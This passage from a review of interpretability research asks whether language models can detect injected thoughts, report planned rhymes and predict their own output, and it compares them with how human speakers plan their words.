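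This mechanism develops in training after the model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B was published in versions from each stage of training. Its false alarms fell to about zero only after a stage that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, and training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

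Some later training seems to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added on every run, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, with no false alarms. The late weakening of the signal in Qwen might have a similar cause, but nobody has tested this.

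### Knowing that something happened, but not what

A model with a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance could detect that something is unusual without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that this is what happens. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

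On their account, a model first registers an anomaly, and then names the right concept only if the injection pushes it to write that word. Three further experiments support this:

- The researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as a prefill. This improved naming much more than it improved detection.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected it at later layers.
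- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones came as late as 43 words in.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer a partial reply. After removing the vector, they asked Qwen to pick the injected concept by number from a shuffled list of nine, so a bias toward writing "death" could not produce the right digit. The answers, read from a late layer, carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald respond that this shows the effects of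 an injection persisting, not the model recognizing them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and add that the model carried the most information about the concept under a prompt where its detection was no better than chance.

Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on mostly separate mechanisms. But detection still varies with content. For example, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments".

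The prefill experiment is harder to explain as a response to disturbance alone, because the model accepted the inserted word more readily when the researchers injected the vector for that word than when they injected the vector for a random word. This would make sense if the model compared the word with its stored prediction, which it could do without being able to name the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald also raise the older worry about a bias towards "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it reported injected thoughts more often in itself than in the other model, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at some layers, because none of these rates matched the rate for the main question.

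Macar and colleagues give another argument against explaining detection as a bias towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. They took the difference between the vectors for two concepts that Gemma detects well, and injected it in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models detect interventions on their hidden states or only detect that something is odd. They added trials that left the hidden states alone but included a prompt telling the model, "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they also often reported an injection on the prompt-only trials. When the researchers added "manipulation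 of the text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its hidden states.

The result fits the finding that Qwen did about as well when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues misdescribed the intervention, but it does not show that the models lack access to their own states. As Singh and colleagues note, a system might register a state's content but not its origin. They also set a stricter standard, that a model should represent its own states as states rather than merely react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeded a certain size would detect many injections without meeting that standard. The gate features in Gemma are more sophisticated, but a more elaborate version of the same kind of mechanism could account for them.

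### Planted states and past words

In the injection experiments, these models detected only states that an experimenter had planted, usually at a strength chosen because it worked. This seriously limits what the experiments show about plans, because a model could be very good at detecting injected thoughts and have no access to its own plans. The gate features respond to activity that doesn't fit the context, whereas a plan to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit" fits the context well.

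The prefill experiment is more relevant, since a comparison between a word and an earlier prediction would also work on ordinary predictions. When a model disowns "bread", it treats the word as the mistake, as Anscombe's shopper would treat the wrong item in the basket. But the model judges the word after it has appeared. People often recognize a name they could not have recalled a moment earlier, and a model might likewise recognize a word it had been about to write without being able to name it in advance.

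The experiment also concerns one word that comes immediately after the sentence, while a rhyme may be planned several tokens ahead. To adapt it, one could let a model read the line about the carrot, prefill the next line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", and ask whether it had meant to end the line that way. Either ending suits the first line, so the text alone gives the model little reason to answer no. The experimenter would then weaken "rabbit" and strengthen "habit" at the line break, and ask again. If the answer changed from no to yes, it would depend on the planning state.

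## Which of its internal states can a model report?

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two parallel pathways, but when asked how it got 95, it describes the standard method of carrying the 1.

The model could report the sum but not the pathways that produced it. A planned rhyme might be reportable, like the sum, or unreportable, like the pathways. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a general way to tell reportable states from unreportable ones. They looked for the part of a model's activity that its reports depend on.

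### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model would become more likely to write, now or later, if one of its hidden states changed slightly. For a single prompt, the answer is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives how much each component of one vector changes when each component of another does. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged them:

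$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer hidden state at the same position or a later one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over positions and passages. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own output step:

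$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Norm rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that such a state tends to make the model write, on average across many texts.

Every token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of points reachable by adding up a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of a hidden state that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and only the next token in the last few. The researchers call the middle layers the "workspace", after a theory of human consciousness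 in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once.

### Naming what it has in mind

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector's contribution to the hidden states with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

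This alone is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. The researchers therefore tested whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. They made concept vectors with the method Lindsey used for concept injection, and split each into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens components at their normal values, swapping the remainder had no effect, so its small influence on the answer must have passed through the J-space.

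In another test, the model read a message saying that someone might have planted a thought in its activity. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read this message, it later named lightning as the thought. It did not write the word earlier in its reply, so the vector did more than make the model write the word at the first opportunity. The model named the planted concept in most trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that most faithfully copy J-space content between positions reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

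The naming test read the model's state immediately before the answer, so the model might have chosen the sport only at that point. A smaller test, in which researchers asked the model to think of an item without revealing it yet, partly addresses this. In seven such prompts, the item it eventually named was already at or near the top of the lens while the model was still reading the request. In the base version of the model, it usually wasn't. The researchers did not swap the item at this stage, so they have not shown that the later answer depended on the early state.

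### Holding a thought while writing something else

The J-space is more than an early version of the output, because it can also contain words that the model isn't about to write. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence about a crooked painting while it concentrated on something else. When they told it to think about citrus fruits, "orange" was the top-ranked word in the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they had it work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared at that point and "seven" in later layers. The model copied the sentence without mentioning either subject.

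The model has limited control over these contents. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect. The model easily held two concepts at once, but combining a concept with a calculation reduced how often the answer appeared from 95% to 72%.

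Activity outside the J-space hardly responded to such instructions. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code that used only activity outside the J-space barely moved. Real Python code did move the probe.

### Using a property without naming it

A model can also use information that never appears as words in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage and asked it for either the next word or a property of the text, such as its tense. When continuing a story, the model correctly put the next word in the past tense, although "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while it was reading the passage.

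Counting characters gives a similar result. As in the earlier study of line widths, the model could break lines at about the right column. While it did so, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

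When Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in its J-space even when its only task was to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. However, the model kept writing in Spanish. The J-space can therefore contain accurate information about what a model is doing without causing that behaviour.

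A model can therefore report the right line length without reporting the state that determines where it breaks the line. Its answer depends on a number in the J-space, but the line break depends on something else. The two usually agree because both come from the same text. Similarly, a driver reads their speed from the dashboard, but altering the display would not change the car's speed.

### An objection that the model doesn't voice

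The J-space can also contain a reaction to words that someone else has put in the model's reply. Gurnee and colleagues first found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then prefilled its reply with the other option. Immediately after this, the token "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when the prefill contained the model's preferred option or a factual mistake, and it was also much weaker in the base model.

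The model's text contained no such objection. It argued for the researchers' chosen option in 88% of cases and ended its reply in 11%. After prefills with a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for a third person, it argued for the inserted answer only 3% of the time. The "BUT" suggests that the model registers a conflict with its preferences. The researchers did not ask the model whether it objected to the choice or whether someone else had written it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have reported the conflict.

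### A coming rhyme

The study does test a planned word in one couplet. Sonnet 4.5 read "The soldier marched into the night," and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Just before the model began the second line, "fight" appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending, which is evidence of backward planning.

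Both "fight" and "light" rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but not the rhyme sound. This means the model was not only looking up the sound at the end of the first line. But the researchers applied the swap at every position, including the one just before "coming", where adding "light" might have made "morning" more likely because the two words are associated. Intervening only at the line break, as in the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, would have been a better test of when the model chose the word.

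The paper's appendix adds poetry prompts in which the researchers checked at the line break for a word the model had to work out in advance. The Jacobian lens detected these words more reliably than two older lenses, one of which detected almost none. The researchers did not ask the model to name its coming rhyme in any of these experiments. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that Claude will tell people what is in its J-space if they ask what it is thinking about. The tests support this for planted concepts and for items the model was told to think of, but not yet for rhymes.

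### A plan or a disposition to speak

Finding "rabbit" in the lens at a line break would not by itself mean that the model planned to write it. The lens uses the same matrix $J_\ell$ on every prompt, so a token's score depends only on the hidden state and not on what the network will do with it. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for the token $w$, the score before rescaling is

$$u_w^{\top} J_\ell\, h_{\ell,t}.$$

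A plan to end this particular line with "rabbit" concerns a particular position $p$ on a particular prompt. To find out whether the state at the line break contributes to it, one would need the effect on the token at $p$:

$$u_w^{\top}\, \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},p}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say. This averaging removes information about how the model uses the state on one occasion. They also tried a version that counts only effects on later tokens, but it still averages in this way, so it can't identify a plan either.

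The J-space often contains words that the model is not about to write. After the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model used "spider" as a step in its reasoning to reach "8", without writing it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6".

A J-lens vector can help a model avoid a word. In one experiment, a prompt described a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers made the model wrongly name France about five times as often. The same removal hardly affected the model when the prompt asked for the country that the sentence did describe. Removing the vector from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both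 cases. The early vector seems to represent the concept in a form that the model can use either to say the word or to avoid it, and the late one is closer to a decision to say it.

A readout can identify a plan only with an intervention that changes both the later word and the words leading up to it. The soldier couplet has such an intervention, but most of the readouts in the study do not.

### What the invited experts concluded

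Anthropic published three commentaries with the paper, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the study. They hold that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace in the brain, and that a conscious machine would need to make information globally available and also monitor itself. They conclude that the J-space meets the first condition and shows preliminary signs of the second, such as reflections on the model's own honesty and words for failure when the model can't suppress a thought.

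They also point to limits. The human workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, while a forward pass runs through the layers once. They think the addition example suggests that the J-space gives a model only partial access to its own processing, though they consider this insufficiently documented. They note that people have the same problem, since people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. They also suggested the test that led to the experiment about avoiding "France".

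Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, divide the paper's conclusion into three claims. The weakest is that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that this stream works like the workspace in global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence strong for the first claim but inconclusive for the second. They point out that the lens selects vectors with large effects on output, so the vectors' unusually broad influence on the network may partly result from how the researchers chose them.

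The difference between the first two claims matters for planning. If all reportable states share one mechanism, a model that can report the sport it is thinking of should also be able to report a rhyme that appears in the same space. If they have separate mechanisms, the model's ability to report sports is only weak evidence that it can report rhymes.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He singled out the soldier couplet as evidence, but could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps did weakly affect what that model reported. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures. Hanna and Ameisen found that the related Qwen3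 models mostly look up their rhymes near the end of the line, so the poetry result may also have failed because Qwen has no early plan for the lens to find.

Nanda also warns that interventions on J-lens vectors can steer a model towards or away from saying a word. If that word affects everything the model writes next, the behaviour may change even though the vector played no part in the model's reasoning. This objection applies less to the change from "coming" to "morning", because it happened before the model wrote "light".

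Gurnee and colleagues report several limits of their method. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows a word like "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". The researchers can't interpret some readouts. They have no principled way to separate thoughts in the workspace from the model's preparation of its next token, and they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The lens also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them.

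### Which planning states could a model report?

Philosophers call a state subpersonal if it belongs to part of a system and helps explain the system's behaviour, but is not available to the system as a whole. The processes that control a person's balance while walking are an example. A planning state in a language model would be subpersonal if it shaped the text but the model could not use it to answer questions or reason about what it was going to write.

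The best candidate for a planning state that a model can report is a single-token word that a large model has chosen early, like "fight" at the start of the soldier couplet. This word is in the J-space, which the model's reports draw on, and changing it there also changes the line. The character count has a reportable version, but that version doesn't control the line break. For the rhyme, the same state seems to guide the writing and be available for a report. This is an inference from two sets of experiments, because the study did not swap a planned rhyme and then ask the model what it was.

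The processes by which a planned word affects earlier words are probably subpersonal, meaning that the model can't observe and report them directly. Examples are choosing "an" because the planned word is "accountant", which depends on the sound of a word not yet written, and comparing a word's length with the space left on a line. Any attention heads that look up a rhyme sound near the end of the first line are probably subpersonal too. The model may be able to describe some of the rules involved, but it could have learned those descriptions from books, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done for addition.

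Sonnet 4.5's mental arithmetic shows the same division. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, but Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there. A model that planned a rhyme in the same way might be able to name the rhyming word but not explain how it chose it.

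Longer plans are harder to classify. The subject of the next paragraph might appear in the J-space as several related words, but a plan for its argument doesn't correspond to a single token, so the plan's absence from the lens would be inconclusive. Small models that choose the rhyme only when they reach it may have no early plan to report.

Even if a word is available to the model, the information that it is planned may not be. "Fight" could be in the J-space because the poem is about a soldier or because the line will end with it, and the lens gives the same token in both cases. When the model followed an instruction to think about something, words such as "thinking" and "focused" appeared alongside the concept, so the J-space can contain some information about what the model is doing with a thought. A similar sign of a planned rhyme might be "ending" or "rhyme" appearing next to "fight"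 at the line break, but not when the soldier's fight is only the subject of the poem.

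## Can a model say in advance what it will write?

Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 name a sport from its J-space, but they did not have it name an upcoming rhyme. Other researchers have asked models to predict their own output, usually a single word or a choice between options. An outsider could often make the same prediction, so most of these tests compare the model's predictions with an outsider's.

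### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the continuation they would write. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers asked for a property of the continuation because a model could produce the continuation itself just by completing the quoted text. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer against what it wrote when given the same sentence start in a separate conversation.

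Without training, the models did about as well as a guesser that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompts not in the training set.

A model could improve in this way just by learning its own habits from the examples. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, that would suggest it uses information the examples don't contain. Researchers call this privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists intermediate plans among the things such access might cover.

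Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the difference can't be explained by one model being better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't remove the difference either.

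The models did no better than the simple guesser on the forecasts that most resemble a planned rhyme, such as the third word of their output, the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful predictions come from self-simulation, in which the network runs the computation it would run on the quoted sentence, produces "Fuji" in a middle layer and extracts the "u" in later layers. One forward pass can do this for a short answer but not for a story.

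Self-simulation would give a model information that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require a plan. The model computes "Fuji" only when asked. A model could forecast its rhymes the same way, by working out again which word it would choose, without using the state at the line break. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly interprets these results as showing that a model can use its learned concepts to model itself, not that it is aware of its own processing.

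### Is the advantage more than similarity?

A model is also the model most similar to itself. Two copies trained from different random starting points might predict each other well, although neither can access the other's hidden states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with this in mind. In one experiment they took the beginning of a text, $C$, and two possible next words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and measured which word each model preferred:

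$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

Song and colleagues also asked each model which word was the better continuation, and measured how strongly its answer favored one word over the other. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but matched its own no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on grammar, gave the same result.

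These models had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. The question also asked which word was better, not which one the model would write, so even a model that could introspect could answer without introspecting.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter standard. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. They compare a model that judges its state from its own text to a person who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept.

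Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Models that had to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Models judging their own sentences did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. This is weak evidence about plans because temperature is applied only after the forward pass, so the network may have no internal state that represents it.

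The standard is hard to apply to a rhyme. A third party could find out how a line ends by letting the model write it, which takes perhaps ten forward passes, about as much compute as asking. A report of a short plan might therefore never count as introspection, even if it came directly from the planning state. The standard is a good test of whether a report is useful, but finding out where the report comes from requires an intervention.

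### Results from 2026

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a forecast of a rhyme in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked ten models to predict a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of their own response to a prompt, without written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, and the comparison did not control for similarity between models. The accuracy figures also combine all ten word positions, including the first, which needs no look-ahead.

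In another of their tasks, GPT-5.2 was given ethical dilemmas and predicted the choice it would make after reasoning. Its prediction was closer to that choice than the answer it gave when it had to choose immediately. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. Alternatively, asking for a prediction may just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. They found that Qwen3-32B spread its attention more widely over the text when making a prediction.

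Other recent results are negative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour in new tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record.

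*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests that such failures occur partly because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. A model may also misunderstand the question. In an example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a model asked to predict its reply to "Hi, my name is Eliza" instead asks whether the user wants to be called Eliza.

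### Thinking of a number

Commitment tests check whether a model has settled on something it hasn't written down. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model playing twenty questions effectively maintains a set of possible objects, rules some out with each answer, and never commits to one.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this by telling 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked about each number, 200 times per number. A model that had chosen one number and answered honestly would satisfy

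$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1.$$

For eleven of the models, the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, mainly because it often said yes to 7. But its sum was 2.18 when the numbers only went up to 3, and 0.08 when they went up to 20, so the sum close to one for ten numbers was probably a coincidence. Even a sum of one doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number, because a model that said yes to each of the ten numbers 10% of the time, at random, would have the same sum.

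In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked the models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o completed only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. This is weaker evidence, because it completed only 21% even when they told it the object at every step, so most of the contradictions must have had another cause.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models choose a secret word and respond to guessed letters. After four turns, they split each game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. The models passed in only 2% to 12% of games. When the models could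 read their private reasoning from earlier turns, which chat software usually discards, they passed in 82% to 98%.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot guarantee consistent answers while keeping the word secret. If "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the letters so far and the player guesses "j", the right response depends on which word is the secret. But the model's probabilities depend only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases.

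This argument rules out a secret that varies between games with identical conversations. A model could still have a secret determined by the conversation. For example, it might always choose "jazz" when someone proposes a game. Hidden states can contain only this second kind of secret, because the same text always produces the same hidden states.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applied this reasoning to Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten options and had to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, the text and hidden states were the same in every run. When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. The differences therefore arose when the model sampled its answer, not when it supposedly made the choice. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability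 of about 99.9%. When a model had already named an option in the text, it stuck to that option in about 99% of cases.

Inconsistent answers in these tests show that the model hadn't settled on one option. Consistent answers could come from a hidden choice, but also from private notes or a default such as 7. A planned rhyme differs from an arbitrary number because the first line of a couplet favours some words, so the state at the line break could favour "rabbit" in every run. However, if the model says "rabbit" when asked, it may have chosen the word only after reading the question. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice.

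### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a model, before it writes a line, which rhyme it will use, and then compared the answer with both the model's hidden state and the finished line. Researchers could do this by combining existing methods.

The test would need a model that plans its rhymes early, which probably rules out the small models that Jacopin studied. Among open models, Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate, because *Where's the Plan?* found that changing the model's state at the line break changes the rhyme. That state may represent only a sound, so the experimenter would first have to find couplets in which replacing one word with another that rhymes with it, such as "rabbit" with "habit", changes the ending. The 1,050 first lines that Maar and colleagues collected would be a good place to start.

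The experiment would split into two branches after the model has read the first line and the line break. In the writing branch, the model writes the second line many times. In the report branch, it answers the question "Which word will end the next line?" in one word, without written reasoning. The question has to come after the line break so that the hidden state there is the same in both branches. An earlier question might prompt the model to prepare an answer that it would not otherwise have prepared. The model also shouldn't write the line after answering, because it would probably make the line fit its answer.

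The experimenter would run both branches twice, once normally and once with "rabbit" weakened and "habit" strengthened at the line break only. Let $p$ be the probability that the line ends in "habit" and $q$ the probability that the model names "habit" in its report. The effects of the swap are

$$\Delta_{\text{line}} = p_{\text{swap}} - p_{\text{normal}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{report}} = q_{\text{swap}} - q_{\text{normal}}.$$

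If the model's reports depend on its plan, the reports should change most for the couplets whose lines change most. Because the model samples its tokens, even a perfect report could give only the probability of each ending and could not correctly predict every line's ending.

The experiment would need four controls:

- A second model, trained on the same record of first lines and endings, predicts the rhyme from the text. Ideally it would be a copy of the first model trained from a different random start. This measures how much anyone could guess without access to the hidden state.
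- The model names any word that rhymes with "grab it". If the swap makes "habit" equally common here, it has only made the model more likely to say the word.
- The model predicts how a different poet would end the couplet. If this answer changes as much as the report, the model is probably reporting what it expects of the text, not what it plans to write.
- The experimenter makes the same swap at a token where it doesn't affect the line, and strengthens an unrelated word at the line break. These test for effects of the disturbance itself.

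| Result of the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The line and the report change to "habit", and the answers to the control questions do not | The report draws on the planning state |
| The line, the report and the answers to the control questions all change | The model is more likely to say "habit" in general |
| The line changes, and the model still names "rabbit" | The planning state guides the writing but not the report, which is a guess from the first line |
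| The report changes, and the line does not | The report draws on a state that does not guide the writing |
| Neither changes | The model has no plan at the line break, or the swap missed it |

The first result would show privileged access to a plan, but it would not meet Singh and colleagues' further condition that a model represent its own states as states. To test for this, the experimenter could ask the model whether it has already chosen a word, and on some trials remove the planned word at the line break without replacing it. If the model's answer changed from yes to no, it would depend on whether a plan was present, not only on which word the plan contained. Even this would not be conclusive, because a simple mechanism that responds to any strongly represented word could produce the same answers.

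## How far ahead do human speakers plan, and do they know their plans?

People also produce sentences one word at a time, and for more than half a century psychologists have studied how far ahead they plan. Most of the evidence comes from slips of the tongue, the time speakers take to start a sentence and, more recently, electrodes in the brain. People are a useful comparison for language models because they usually know, at least in outline, what they are about to say, though they know much less about how they produce the words.

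### From message to speech

Most theories of speaking build on psychologist Willem Levelt's 1989 model, which Wheeldon and Konopka (2023) summarize in *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production*. The speaker first forms a message, a representation of what they want to convey that is not yet ordered like a sentence. They then choose words and arrange them grammatically, work out the sounds and rhythm, and finally move the tongue and lips. The model also includes a monitor, which lets speakers check and correct their own speech.

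Suppose someone is describing a picture of bees stinging a man. The message includes who is doing what to whom, but not whether to mention the man or the bees first. Speakers prefer to start with people, so they may well say "A man is being stung by bees". For each word, the speaker first selects an entry called a lemma, which has the word's meaning and grammar but not its sounds, and then retrieves the sounds.

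According to Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, people produce two or three words a second in fluent conversation. They can keep this up because the stages of speech production overlap. Eye-tracking studies show this overlap. A speaker describing a picture of a man being stung by bees looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", then at the bees for about a second while saying "A man is stung by". Psychologists call this incremental planning, but they disagree about how much of a sentence is ready at each stage when the speaker begins.

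### What slips of the tongue show

A speaker who says "She ate a park in the sandwich" has swapped two words. "Park" came out three words early, so the speaker must already have selected it when they reached the place meant for "sandwich". When speakers swap sounds instead of whole words, the sounds usually come from words that are closer together. In an example from the psychologist Merrill Garrett, someone who meant "pots and pans" said they had a lot of "pons and pats" to wash. The speaker had the "n" of "pans" available before finishing "pots", but the two words belong to the same short phrase.

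From such errors, Garrett concluded that speakers plan words over a longer stretch than sounds. But slips occur only about once in a thousand words, and as Smith and Wheeldon point out in *Horizontal Information Flow in Spoken Sentence Production*, they may reflect a system that has gone wrong, not how it normally works.

Smith and Wheeldon therefore looked for the same difference in correct speech. Participants saw a picture next to a written word and described how the two moved across a screen. When the two moved together, participants said something like "The saw and the axe move down", which puts both nouns in one phrase. When the two moved towards or away from each other, participants said something like "The saw moves towards the axe", which puts the nouns in different phrases. Whether or not the nouns shared a phrase, participants took longer to start speaking when the nouns were related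 in meaning, as with "saw" and "axe", than when they were unrelated, as with "saw" and "cat". Participants started sooner when the nouns sounded alike, but only if the nouns were in the same phrase.

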